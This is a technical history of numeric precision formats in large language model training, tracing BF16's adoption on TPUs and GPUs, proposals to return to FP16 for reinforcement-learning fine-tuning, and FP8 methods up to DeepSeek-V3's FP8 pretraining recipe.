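Google's T5, an 11-billion-parameter Transformer from October 2019, is the earliest very large model that was probably trained in BF16. The *Model pre-training precision database* lists it under BF16 because it was trained on TPU v3 chips, and any model trained on a TPU v2 or later almost certainly used the format. After talking to the T5 researcher Colin Raffel, one contributor to the database thought for a time that the model had been trained in FP32, but later corrected this as a miscommunication. The database also lists EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J under BF16, the format given in its code repository.

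*Scaling Language Models* (December 2021) documents a much larger run, the training of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by DeepMind, Google's sister company. Gopher is the largest in a family of models, and DeepMind trained those below 7.1 billion parameters with FP32 weights and BF16 activations, as Google advised. It stored the weights of the 7.1-billion-parameter model and Gopher in BF16 too. This halved the size of Gopher's weights, which would take 1.12 terabytes in FP32.

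Weights stored only in BF16 lose small updates under ordinary rounding, so DeepMind updated them with stochastic rounding. It later found that this did not fully recover the performance of training with FP32 weights.

DeepMind's finding qualifies the more hopeful conclusion of *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* a year earlier, although DeepMind did not describe using Kahan summation as well. DeepMind also tightened gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) from 1 to 0.25 for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and Gopher, to keep them stable. Both models had BF16 weights and were the largest in the family, so either their precision or their size could have made the tighter cap necessary.

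### BF16 arrives on GPUs

Other chip designers had adopted BF16 by the time Nvidia did. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (June 2020) cites specifications from Intel (2018) and Arm (2019) alongside Nvidia's description of the A100.

Nvidia's A100 had the same peak throughput in FP16 and BF16, so laboratories already training in FP16 would not gain speed by switching. BF16 offered them stability and simpler software, but teams whose FP16 runs worked had little reason to change. Teams with V100s could not switch because those chips had no BF16 circuits.

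Library support also took time. The automatic mixed precision that PyTorch made official in July 2020 used only FP16 on GPUs. PyTorch 1.10, released in October 2021, let users choose BF16 instead, 17 months after Nvidia announced the A100. That month, Microsoft and Nvidia announced MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model trained on A100s. A table in Huawei's developer documentation lists MT-NLG under BF16 and GPT-3 and OPT-175B under FP16. The table is a second-hand source, but it fits with advice from the developers of DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, Microsoft's and Nvidia's training libraries, who recommended against FP16 after training MT-NLG.

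EleutherAI changed number formats when it changed chips. It trained GPT-J on TPUs in BF16, then the larger GPT-NeoX-20B on Nvidia GPUs in FP16, according to its configuration files.

### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, a model from the BigScience project coordinated by Hugging Face, were almost the same size and were trained on A100s within a few months of each other. OPT-175B stayed in FP16, while BLOOM moved to BF16.

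| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| GPUs | 992 A100s | 384 A100s |
| Training period | November 2021 to January 2022 | March to July 2022 |
| Format of the matrix products | FP16 with dynamic loss scaling | BF16 |
| Kept in FP32 | Optimiser state | Weights, accumulated gradients and optimiser state |
| Sustained speed per GPU | Up to 147 trillion operations per second | About 150 trillion operations per second |

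Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the training loss of OPT-175B diverged repeatedly. The divergences tended to coincide with the loss-scaling factor crashing to zero and the final layer's activations spiking. They recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint at which the scaling factor was still at least 1.

Sixteen overflows in a row reduce the loss-scaling factor from 65,536 to 1, and below 1 it shrinks the gradients it is meant to enlarge. Loss scaling also acts only on the backward pass, so a smaller factor does not help if an activation exceeds 65,504 in the forward pass. The software then skips step after step while the factor falls towards zero. The spikes that Zhang and colleagues saw in the final layer fit this explanation.

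But they reported a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. A run that diverges because its learning rate is too high also produces large gradients, which would reduce the factor. A lower learning rate rescued the run, which supports this explanation. Resetting the factor alone rescued some runs and not others. The team also lowered gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, tried a simpler optimiser that soon stopped making progress, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, which reduced the pressure on the activations. BF16 would have removed the overflows, but perhaps not all of the instability.

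Meta published its daily notes on the run, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, one reader's summary, reports that the team chose the ReLU activation function because it could not get swish to work well in mixed precision, so FP16 may also have constrained the design of the network. *OPT-175B*, another page based on the notes, calculates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Hardware failures alone caused at least 35 manual restarts, so most of the lost time cannot confidently be attributed to FP16.

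Before its main run, BigScience spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that trials of this model in FP16, on V100s, diverged beyond recovery, and that the researchers suspected the format was the cause. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says, "Training huge LLM models in FP16 is a no-no." In January 2022, knowing that the final run would use A100s, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team wrote a BF16 optimiser for it. The optimiser added up gradients in FP32, which mattered because BLOOM's software split each batch into small pieces and summed their gradients before updating the weights.

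BLOOM then trained for three and a half months, and Hugging Face credits BF16 with turning a potential nightmare into a relatively smooth process. The change did not reduce speed either. BigScience reported about 150 trillion operations per second, presumably per GPU, which is close to OPT's 147 trillion. Both are a little under half of the A100's peak.

The evidence against FP16 is weaker than the slogan suggests, because the 104-billion-parameter trials differed from the final run in more than the format. They ran on V100s, and at first their initial weights were also badly scaled. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, an engineering guide, reports that those trials could not get past the first few thousand iterations until the team found that Megatron-LM's default standard deviation for the initial random weights, 0.02, was far too large for the model. OPT started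 with a standard deviation of 0.006 and still diverged, so that fault can't explain everything. OPT also seems to have kept its weights in FP16 without an FP32 master copy, which may have contributed. Neither team published a comparison of the same model in both formats on the same GPUs.

Timing may explain Meta's choice better than a judgement about the two formats. OPT's main run began in November 2021, weeks after PyTorch's automatic mixed precision added BF16 support on GPUs and two months before a DeepSpeed developer wrote the BF16 optimiser for BLOOM.

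### The case for going back to FP16

BF16's coarse spacing caused a new problem once developers began to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the well-scored answers more likely. Usually a fast inference engine runs the model to produce the answers, and a separate training engine calculates the gradients. Both engines should assign the same probability to the same answer, but they group their operations differently, and in BF16 the order of operations can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again gives 256 in BF16, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time, but adding the two ones first gives 258. FP16 gives 258 in either order.

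This disagreement biases training. If the training engine assigns an answer probability π and the inference engine assigns it μ, the gradient formula applies to answers sampled from π, but the actual answers are sampled from μ. Earlier fixes multiplied each answer's contribution by π/μ or a capped version of it. Qi and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, estimated the extra computation at about 25% of training compute. They proposed running both engines in FP16 instead, which rounds more finely than bfloat16.

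Qi and colleagues first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without training it, on questions from the AMC and AIME mathematics contests. With answers of up to 32,000 tokens, it scored 62.35% on AMC in BF16 and 63.10% in FP16. With shorter answers on AIME, it scored 22.60% in BF16 and 20.10% in FP16. FP16 did not make the model better at mathematics, but it brought the two engines' probabilities much closer together. In training, they report that FP16 gave more stable runs, faster learning and better final results across several training algorithms, two software frameworks and multiple models, including one with 14 billion parameters.

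They argue that BF16's range matters less at this stage because pretraining has settled the size of a model's weights and activations. This is plausible for the models they tried, but a model pretrained in BF16 may have values that FP16 cannot represent. Users who ran BF16-trained models in FP16 had already had problems, according to the *Model pre-training precision database*.

In the later paper *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) keep BF16 but change how the software rounds the FP32 master weights to BF16 for the inference engine. An update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight is lost in the rounding. The usual optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate, about 0.000001 here, so a single update changes the BF16 value only for weights smaller than about 0.00026. In FP16 the limit would be about 0.002.

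In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the BF16 weights changed at each step, and that the copy used to generate answers was 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. In one experiment with 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised an FP32 copy from 17% to 84% correct, while a BF16 copy was still at 19% after three updates.

Their remedy, Fair Cast, exports the weights with stochastic rounding and calculates the training loss on the exported copy. Both parts were necessary, and one version with only the new rounding collapsed to 0% correct in all four long runs. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, Fair Cast beat ordinary rounding in 18, tied in 6 and lost in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and on one set of puzzles the accuracy of a Fair Cast run also fell sharply near the end, so it is too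 early to say whether the method works for large models.

So far, a return to FP16 has only been proposed, and only for this stage of training. Gao and Gao examined six open-source reinforcement-learning frameworks a year after the FP16 proposal and found that all of them still rounded weights to BF16 for the inference engine. Qi and colleagues themselves call BF16's wide range excellent for pretraining.

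### The four dates for BF16

| Event | Google TPUs | Months after TPU v2 | Nvidia GPUs | Months after the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware shipping | May 2017 (TPU v2 announced) | 0 | May 2020 (A100) | 0 |
| Usable software | By April 2018 (TensorFlow 1.7.0) | At most 11 | October 2021 (PyTorch 1.10) | 17 |
| First large public training run | October 2019 (T5) | 29 | October 2021 (MT-NLG) | 17 |
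| Half of known models | Around year three, for both platforms together, in Epoch AI's survey | | | |

The TPU has no shipping date in the usual sense, because Google was its own first customer. Outside users had access by April 2018 at the latest, when RiseML tested one. Counted from then, the lag before T5 shortens to 18 months. Gopher came 55 months after TPU v2, and its paper states the format explicitly. However, treating Gopher as the first large run would require a much larger model for bfloat16 than for FP16, where the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM model counted.

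On GPUs, the software and the first large run date from the same month because Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG with their own libraries and did not have to wait for PyTorch's automatic mixed precision. Under a stricter standard of evidence, the first large run would be BLOOM, whose developers described their use of BF16 in detail. BLOOM finished training in July 2022, 26 months after Nvidia announced the A100.

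The lag between hardware support and the first large training run was longer on TPUs than on Nvidia GPUs, even though the TPU software was ready sooner. The most likely reason is that hardly anyone was training language models with billions of parameters in any format in 2017 and 2018.

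## FP8 on Hopper GPUs before DeepSeek-V3

*Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2018) described an FP8 method nearly four years before any Nvidia GPU could run it at speed. The first to do so was the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, in October 2022. By contrast, Narang and colleagues published the FP16 recipe three months after the first V100s shipped.

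### From one format to two

Wang's team at IBM used a single format with five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, the layout later called E5M2, and simulated it on ordinary GPUs. They also wanted to shorten the running totals inside each matrix multiplication to 16 bits, because wide adders would cancel much of the area and power savings of an 8-bit chip. Their 16-bit format had nine mantissa bits, so a running total of ones would stop at 1,024, and a layer that added 4,096 ones would return a quarter of the right answer. The team therefore added the products in groups of 64 and then added the subtotals. Each group of ones comes to exactly 64 and the 64 subtotals to exactly 4,096, because no addition involves two numbers that differ by more than a factor of 64.

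They tested six image and speech networks and called the results almost identical to FP32. But test error rose by 0.35 to 0.75 percentage points in all six, which looks more like a small real loss of accuracy than noise. The last layer also had to stay in 16 bits. When the team moved it and the input to softmax into FP8, the image classifier AlexNet's error rose from 42.3% to 52.1%.

Intel researchers extended the single-format approach to larger image networks and to translation in *Mixed Precision Training With 8-bit Floating Point* (2019), using 16-bit master weights and a modified form of loss scaling. But in IBM's follow-up, *Hybrid 8-bit Floating Point (HFP8) Training and Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Choi and colleagues found that one format was not enough. The five-exponent-bit format lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, by about 1%, and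 that of its narrower versions by 2% to 3%. Transformer translation models learned more slowly and finished with lower scores.

Sun's team attributed this to a difference between the two passes of training. Rounding errors in weights and activations directly affect the network's output, so the forward pass needs finely spaced values. Rounding changes a number by up to 11% in E5M2 and up to 6% in E4M3. Gradients in the backward pass vary widely in size, so range matters more there. The largest E5M2 number is about 3.8 billion times the smallest positive one, compared with about 229,000 times for E4M3.

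The team therefore used four exponent bits in the forward pass and five in the backward pass, with dynamic loss scaling for the gradients. Both MobileNetV2 and the Transformer recovered their accuracy. Arithmetic units that supported both formats were only 5% larger than units for the four-exponent-bit format alone.

They also found that the last layer was so sensitive because the scores that go into softmax can be large, and short formats have wide gaps between large numbers. In E4M3, for example, 20.3 and 20.9 both round to 20, so softmax gives both words the same probability. If the software subtracts the largest score before rounding, the two scores become −0.6 and 0, which remain distinct in E4M3. With this change the last layer could run in FP8 too, which matters in language models because their last layer has one output for every word in the vocabulary.

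The British chip maker Graphcore tested the split more systematically in *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (Noune, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers reduced one kind of tensor at a time to 8 bits in a translation Transformer and left the rest in FP32. Translation quality fell slightly when activations had two mantissa bits, but not when they had three. Activation gradients, the G of the linear layer, worked well with five exponent bits, but quality fell significantly with four. The weights worked in either format. In one later test with all the gradients in the four-exponent-bit format, the trained model scored 0.00 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 25.58 for FP32.

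Noune's results were weaker on BERT-Large, the largest network in the study. With the recommended mix, the loss in the second phase of pretraining was 1.86 to 1.92, depending on how the team scaled the gradients, compared with 1.85 in FP16. Three of the four settings were significantly worse than the baseline.

### The 2022 proposal and its simulated 175B run

Micikevicius and colleagues reached the same division between E4M3 and E5M2 in September 2022, a month before the first H100 systems shipped. They wrote that some networks could train with only one of the two formats, but others needed both or had to keep many more tensors in a longer format. E5M2 is FP16 with fewer mantissa bits, so converting between them is simple. Vendors' formats still differed. For example, Graphcore's version with four exponent bits has a maximum of 240, compared with 448 for E4M3.

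Their experiments were the first to reach the size of GPT-3, but they didn't use FP8 hardware. The team rounded the inputs of each matrix multiplication to FP8, then converted them back to a 16-bit format and multiplied them there, because emulating FP8 arithmetic would have been too slow for large models. This method tests whether a network can learn from FP8 inputs, but it can't reveal problems in how a particular chip adds up FP8 products. Hopper's Tensor Cores had such a problem, and DeepSeek later had to work around it.

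| GPT model | Perplexity, 16-bit baseline | Perplexity, simulated FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters | 19.14 | 19.24 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 |
| 175 billion (at 75% of training) | 6.65 | 6.68 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The 175B comparison stops at three-quarters of the run because the BF16 baseline had not finished. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the loss gap at that point is about 0.24%. Micikevicius's team attributed the differences to run-to-run noise. Noise could explain any one of them, but they went in the same direction for all five GPT models, so a small real penalty is more likely. Whether a developer would accept it depends on how much time FP8 saves.

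### Transformer Engine and its scale factors

Nvidia's Transformer Engine library supplies FP8 versions of Transformer layers for the new circuits. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) dates the library to 2022. If that is right, usable software arrived no more than about three months after the first H100 systems, whereas Apex arrived about a year after the V100.

FP16 training skips a weight update after each overflow. Micikevicius and colleagues argued against doing this in FP8 because its narrow range would cause overflows so often that training would lose too many updates. They recommended giving each tensor its own scale factor and clipping any value above FP8's maximum to that maximum.

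The ideal factor depends on the largest value in the tensor, and finding that value takes time. The software has to read the whole tensor once to find the maximum and again to convert it. Perez, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point*, a second Graphcore study, warn that on chips with little fast on-chip memory this extra trip could cancel the gain from FP8 multiplication. Transformer Engine can avoid the trip with a recipe called delayed scaling, which NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* describes:

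1. Keep a history of the tensor's largest absolute value over the last several training steps.
2. Calculate the scale factor from the history, for example as 448 divided by the largest value in it.
3. Multiply the tensor by the factor and convert it to FP8.
4. Run the matrix multiplication, then undo the scaling in the higher-precision result.
5. Add this step's largest value to the history.

A single outlier can cause errors twice under this recipe. Suppose the largest activation in a tensor has been 4 for many steps, so the scale factor is 112. An activation of 0.0005 is scaled to 0.056, which E4M3 stores as 0.0547, an error of about 2%. Then one batch produces an activation of 400. The history does not contain it yet, so the software multiplies it by 112, gets 44,800 and clips that to 448. After unscaling, the outlier becomes 4, a hundredth of its true value.

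On the next step the activations return to normal, but the history now includes 400, so the factor falls to 1.12. The activation of 0.0005 becomes 0.00056, which E4M3 rounds to zero because its smallest positive number is about 0.002. Activations this small keep rounding to zero until the 400 drops out of the history. NVIDIA acknowledges that such spikes can contaminate the history and may make training diverge.

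Transformer Engine also offers a recipe that calculates the scaling factor from the tensor's current values. NVIDIA reports that this improves convergence, since a spike no longer affects later steps. The 0.0005 still becomes zero in the step where the 400 appears, though, because the whole tensor shares one factor. Later recipes addressed this by giving each small block of a tensor its own factor.

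### How many scale factors a model needs

The 2022 studies reached different conclusions about whether every tensor needed its own scaling factor. Noune's team had matched FP32 on several networks with one fixed shift for each kind of tensor, the same in every layer. Micikevicius's team ran a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model trained in BF16 in E4M3, without further training. Several fixed shifts worked when only the inputs to matrix multiplications were in FP8, but no single shift was good enough when the residual connections (the sums that carry a layer's input past it) were in FP8 as well. In that case, perplexity was 12.59 with the standard exponent bias of 7, compared with 10.19 in BF16. Separate factors for each tensor lowered it to 10.44.

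Perez's team compared the two approaches during training. They fine-tuned GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on short language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Their own method scaled each tensor by the largest power of two that kept its current maximum within the format's range, then lowered the exponent by three as a safety margin. They needed the margin because they summed the products in FP16, which overflows easily when the inputs are near the top of their range.

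With separate factors, FP8 matched FP16 at every size. On the sentence task the 13-billion-parameter model scored 88.28% in FP8 and 88.26% in FP16. A single constant factor also worked, but over a narrower range as the models grew:

| Parameters | Constant scale factors that kept at least 99.5% of FP16 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 111 million | 2⁻³ to 2² |
| 590 million | 2⁻² to 2² |
| 1.3 billion | 2⁻² to 2¹ |
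| 6.7 billion | 2⁻¹ to 2¹ |
| 13 billion | 2⁻¹ to 2⁰ |

For the two largest models, even a factor within the range could fail, and changing the random seed could make a run diverge. Developers therefore could not assume that settings from a small trial would work for a larger model. The study also covered the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, but only for inference (running a finished model), where FP8 and FP16 gave comparable scores. Its training evidence comes only from fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters that others had pretrained.

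### FP8-LM and its speed on H100s

Transformer Engine used FP8 only for the matrix multiplications in linear layers. In October 2023, Peng et al. at Microsoft argued that this left much of the benefit unused, because master weights, gradients and optimiser states stayed in higher-precision formats. Their framework, FP8-LM, reduced the precision of these as well.

The standard optimiser, Adam, stores four numbers for each parameter: the master weight, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of its square. In FP32 these take 16 bytes. FP8-LM stores the gradient and its average in FP8 and the other two in FP16, for a total of 6 bytes. For 175 billion parameters, this reduces the total from 2.8 terabytes to 1.05 terabytes. The team chose this split by testing formats on a model with 125 million parameters. FP8 master weights gave a worse loss, and the run diverged when the average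 of the squares was in FP8, because squaring a small gradient makes it even smaller.

FP8-LM also sends gradients between GPUs in FP8. Each GPU calculates gradients on its own share of the data, and the cluster then averages them. Dividing each GPU's gradient by the number of GPUs before adding can round small values to zero, while adding first can cause overflow. To limit both problems, FP8-LM multiplies the gradients by a factor that halves when more than 0.001% of them reach the FP8 maximum and otherwise doubles gradually over 1,000 steps. Before adding their gradients, the GPUs also use one shared scale factor for each tensor, the smallest that any of them requires.

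Peng's team timed a 175-billion-parameter GPT model on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The BF16 baseline was Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

| Setup | Micro-batch | Memory per GPU | Sequences per second | Speed compared with BF16 | Share of peak throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (Megatron-LM) | 1 | 66.1 GB | 22.4 | – | 39.0% |
| Transformer Engine | 1 | 69.6 GB | 28.7 | +28% | 24.9% |
| FP8-LM | 1 | 40.3 GB | 27.1 | +21% | 23.9% |
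| FP8-LM | 4 | 57.7 GB | 39.3 | +75% | 34.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a 75% gain in speed and a 39% cut in memory, but no single run achieved both. The micro-batch size is the number of sequences a GPU processes at once, and larger sizes use the chip more efficiently. The 75% gain comes from comparing FP8-LM at a micro-batch size of four with BF16 at one, and FP8-LM saved only 13% of memory in that run. At equal micro-batch sizes, FP8-LM used 39% less memory than BF16 and was 21% faster, though slightly slower than Transformer Engine.

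The 75% gain still matters to a team short of memory. Going from one sequence to four took FP8-LM another 17.4 gigabytes. If BF16 needed at least as much, it would have reached 83.5 gigabytes, more than the card has. But most of the 75% comes from using less memory, and faster arithmetic alone gives a gain of 21% to 28% at equal micro-batches. On models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, Transformer Engine was about 41% faster than BF16. FP8 delivered roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the extra speed advertised for the H100, whose peak throughput doubles in FP8.

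The evidence on quality was weaker for the largest model. The loss curves for FP8-LM and BF16 almost overlapped at 7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The average score on nine standard tests fell from 58.4 with BF16 to 58.0 with FP8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 61.0 to 60.4 for the 13-billion one. To save money and energy, the team trained the 175B model on 40 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the others. That was enough to measure speed but not to show that a model of that size would stay stable through a full pretraining run.

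### Inflection-2

On 22 November 2023, Inflection AI announced the first large model with a disclosed FP8 training run. *Inflection-2* (2023) states that the company trained the model on 5,000 H100s "in fp8 mixed precision" for about 10²⁵ operations. The announcement came 13 months after the first H100 systems shipped and more than a year before DeepSeek-V3.

The announcement gives no other detail about the FP8 method, including the library, the scaling recipe and which layers stayed in a longer format. It also has no loss curve or BF16 comparison. The benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well FP8 worked. Inflection AI reported that the model beat Google's PaLM 2 Large, which it placed in the same class of training compute, on most standard tests. This makes a serious numerical failure unlikely, but better data or a better architecture could have hidden a modest loss in quality from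 FP8.

The scale of the run is at least consistent with the speeds that Peng's team measured. Their 175B model reached 493 trillion operations per second per GPU with Transformer Engine, and at that rate 5,000 H100s would complete 10²⁵ operations in about 47 days. At their BF16 rate of 386 trillion, it would take about 60 days. The real run may have been slower, since Peng's team used far fewer GPUs and larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication and breakdowns.

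Inflection AI also had unusually close ties to Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI debuts new flagship Inflection-2 LLM trained on 5,000 H100 chips* (2023) lists Nvidia among the investors in its $1.3 billion funding round that June, and the company thanked Nvidia for help building its cluster. Inflection may have had engineering support that other developers lacked, so its 13-month lag was probably close to the shortest practical lag.

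### Why most developers stayed with BF16 through 2024

In October 2023, Peng's team described support for FP8 training as "rare and limited" and BF16 as the common choice for large language models. Developers have seldom explained publicly why they did not switch to FP8, so the reasons must be inferred from the measurements.

Many teams did not yet have H100s, and Inflection AI itself had only just moved to them from A100s. Teams that had them could stay in BF16 and still train much faster than before, with code they trusted and no scale factors to manage.

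For these teams, the further gain from FP8 was modest compared with the risk. Transformer Engine would save roughly 13 days of a 60-day run of Inflection-2's size. If the run diverged late, restarting from an old checkpoint and finding the cause could use up much of that saving. The risk was hard to estimate because larger models were more sensitive to the choice of scale factor in Perez's tests.

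Transformer Engine also used more memory than BF16 in Peng's tests, by 5% at 175 billion parameters and 11% to 12% on the smaller models. A team whose BF16 run nearly filled its GPUs might have had to cut the micro-batch and lose some of the expected speedup. FP8-LM solved the memory problem, but it also changed the optimiser and the communication between GPUs, so a cautious team had more to check.

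The most important obstacle may have been the lack of a public example. At the start of 2024, the largest FP8 experiments were a simulation, a 175B-parameter training run that stopped at 40 billion tokens, and a commercial model whose developer had disclosed one sentence about its method. None gave other developers a complete recipe that had worked for an entire large pretraining run on Hopper GPUs. Some laboratories may have worked out such a recipe privately.

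## DeepSeek-V3's FP8 pretraining run and the use of FP8 since

The missing public example came in December 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) released DeepSeek-V3 and described its FP8 method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The model is a mixture of experts. In 58 of its 61 layers, it replaces a single large sub-network with 256 small ones called experts, plus one that every token uses. A gate sends each token to eight of the 256, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

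DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a Hopper chip like the H100, but to comply with regulations it has slower links to the other GPUs in its server (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900). Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.3 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek reports that the loss never spiked beyond recovery and that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

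### What ran in FP8 and what did not

DeepSeek-V3's training used FP8 inputs for all three matrix products of a linear layer, X W, G Wᵀ and Xᵀ G, and produced the results in BF16 or FP32. The last product reuses X during the backward pass, so the GPU has to keep it in memory until then. DeepSeek stored X in FP8, which takes half the space of BF16.

| Part of the training step | Format |
|---|---|
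| The three matrix products of linear layers | FP8 inputs; BF16 or FP32 results |
| Activations stored for the backward pass | FP8, with a 12-bit exception |
| Activations on their way to the experts | FP8 |
| Results on their way back from the experts | BF16 |
| Embeddings, output head, expert gating, normalisation, attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Adam's two running averages | BF16 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |

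The 12-bit exception covers the inputs of the linear layer that follows attention. The backward pass of attention also uses these inputs and is sensitive to errors in them, so DeepSeek stored them with five exponent bits and six mantissa bits. Other parts stayed in a longer format because they were sensitive to errors, or because they took so little compute that FP8 would hardly have shortened the run.

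DeepSeek was fairly cautious about the precision of its optimiser, which uses four numbers per parameter. These take 12 bytes, compared with 16 in plain FP32 and 6 in Microsoft's FP8-LM.

Traffic between GPUs mattered more for this model than for most because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to cross the network in every expert layer. One token's activations are 7,168 numbers, which take about 7 kilobytes in FP8 and 14 in BF16. DeepSeek sent activations to the experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so the round trip needed three bytes per number instead of four.

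Zhao and colleagues also tried to speed up the return transfer with an 8-bit logarithmic format, which spaces its values evenly between the logarithms of the smallest and largest numbers in a group. In simulations on dense models of about 7 billion parameters, it gave higher training accuracy than either FP8 variant, and a 10-bit version came close to BF16. But Hopper GPUs are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and the conversions could have added 50% to 100% to the transfer time, so DeepSeek did not use the format.

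### A scale factor for every 128 activations

Transformer Engine's recipes gave each tensor one scale factor, so a single outlier could reduce the precision of the other values. Suppose a tensor holds the activations of 4,096 tokens, about 29 million numbers, and one of them is 2,000 while nearly all the others are below 1. To fit the outlier within E4M3's maximum of 448, the software has to multiply the whole tensor by 0.224, which pushes the small activations into a range where E4M3 has few values or none.

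DeepSeek gave every 128 neighbouring activations of a token their own factor. It called such a group a 1×128 tile, and each token's 7,168 activations make up 56 of them. If the largest activation in a tile is 0.7, its factor is 448 / 0.7 = 640, whatever happens elsewhere in the tensor. After the software converts an activation to E4M3 and undoes the scaling, the results are:

| True activation | One factor for the whole tensor (0.224) | One factor for the tile (640) |
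|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.698 | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.026 (13% too small) | 0.031 (4% too large) |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.00195 (2% too small) |

The outlier still harms the other 127 numbers in its tile, but it no longer affects the other 29 million in the tensor. Even a 32-bit scaling factor per tile would add only a quarter of a bit of storage per activation.

For weights, DeepSeek used 128×128 blocks with one scaling factor each. It calculated all the factors from the current values, which avoids the weakness of delayed scaling but requires extra memory traffic. The GPU reads 128 BF16 values, writes them back in FP8 and then reads them again to multiply them. DeepSeek asked chip makers to combine the conversion with the memory transfer.

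Small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 for every tensor, including the gradients, for which earlier methods had used E5M2. Because each group of 128 has its own scaling factor, the format has to cover only the range within the group, so DeepSeek could use for precision a bit that E5M2 uses for range.

The shape of the groups mattered as much as their size. DeepSeek tried 128×128 blocks for the tensors in G Wᵀ, the product that carries gradients down to earlier layers, which would have simplified the software because a square block stays a block when the matrix is transposed. However, a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way for about 300 billion tokens diverged. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ greatly in size from one token to the next, so a block spanning 128 tokens applies one scaling factor to both large and tiny gradients. A 1×128 tile avoids this because it covers only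 one token.

The backward pass computes Xᵀ G, which sums over tokens instead of channels, so it needs tiles that run the other way, 128×1. The software has to read X back, undo its scaling, transpose it and scale it again, and each conversion can add a rounding error. DeepSeek therefore restricted the scaling factors to powers of two for the sensitive activations after attention. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so switching tiles adds no new rounding.

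### Partial sums in FP32

Users found for themselves that Hopper's Tensor Cores add FP8 products less precisely than FP16 or BF16 products. DeepSeek found that the cores keep only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. Zhao and colleagues later gave the figure as 13 fraction bits, which probably excludes the leading 1. The core takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, and drops any bits that fall below the last one it keeps. It then adds the results in a 22-bit register with 13 mantissa bits.

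When the running total is between 512 and 1,024, such a register can hold only multiples of 0.0625, so adding a subtotal of 1.6 raises the total by either 1.5625 or 1.625, an error of about 2% of the subtotal. FP32 values in that range are 0.00006 apart.

DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with sums of 4,096 products each and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2%. It also noted that a few FP8 frameworks, including Nvidia's, still used low-precision accumulation by default.

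DeepSeek's remedy was to copy the partial sum from the Tensor Core to the GPU's general-purpose cores after every 128 products and add it to an FP32 total there. A sum of 4,096 products becomes 32 short sums in the Tensor Core's register and 32 additions in FP32. IBM's team had done something similar in simulation in 2018, with groups of 64.

The copying takes time, but Hopper normally keeps two groups of threads active, so one can multiply while the other copies. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without adding much overhead.

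The 128-product interval also matches the length of a tile. Each tile has its own scale factor, so products from different tiles cannot be added together until software has undone their scaling. Hopper's Tensor Cores accept only one factor per tensor. But the partial sums were already leaving the Tensor Cores every 128 products, so the general-purpose cores could multiply each sum by its tile's factor before adding it to the FP32 total.

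Zhao and colleagues say that constant data movement between the two kinds of core still limits efficiency. They ask for longer accumulation registers and for Tensor Cores that apply group scale factors themselves, and they cite Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, as an example of the latter.

### How much the FP8 run proves

Before the main run, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion, each in both FP8 and BF16. The loss gap between the two formats stayed below 0.25%. DeepSeek calls this well within the range of training randomness, but it appears to have trained only one pair of models at each size, so the results cannot show how much two runs with the same setup would differ. The 175-billion-parameter model trained with simulated FP8 in 2022 had a gap of about the same size.

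These were by far the longest FP8 tests yet published at such model sizes, but 0.9 trillion tokens is only 6% of DeepSeek-V3's training data. The 671-billion-parameter model was not also trained in BF16, so the main run is evidence that FP8 training is stable but not that it matches BF16 in quality.

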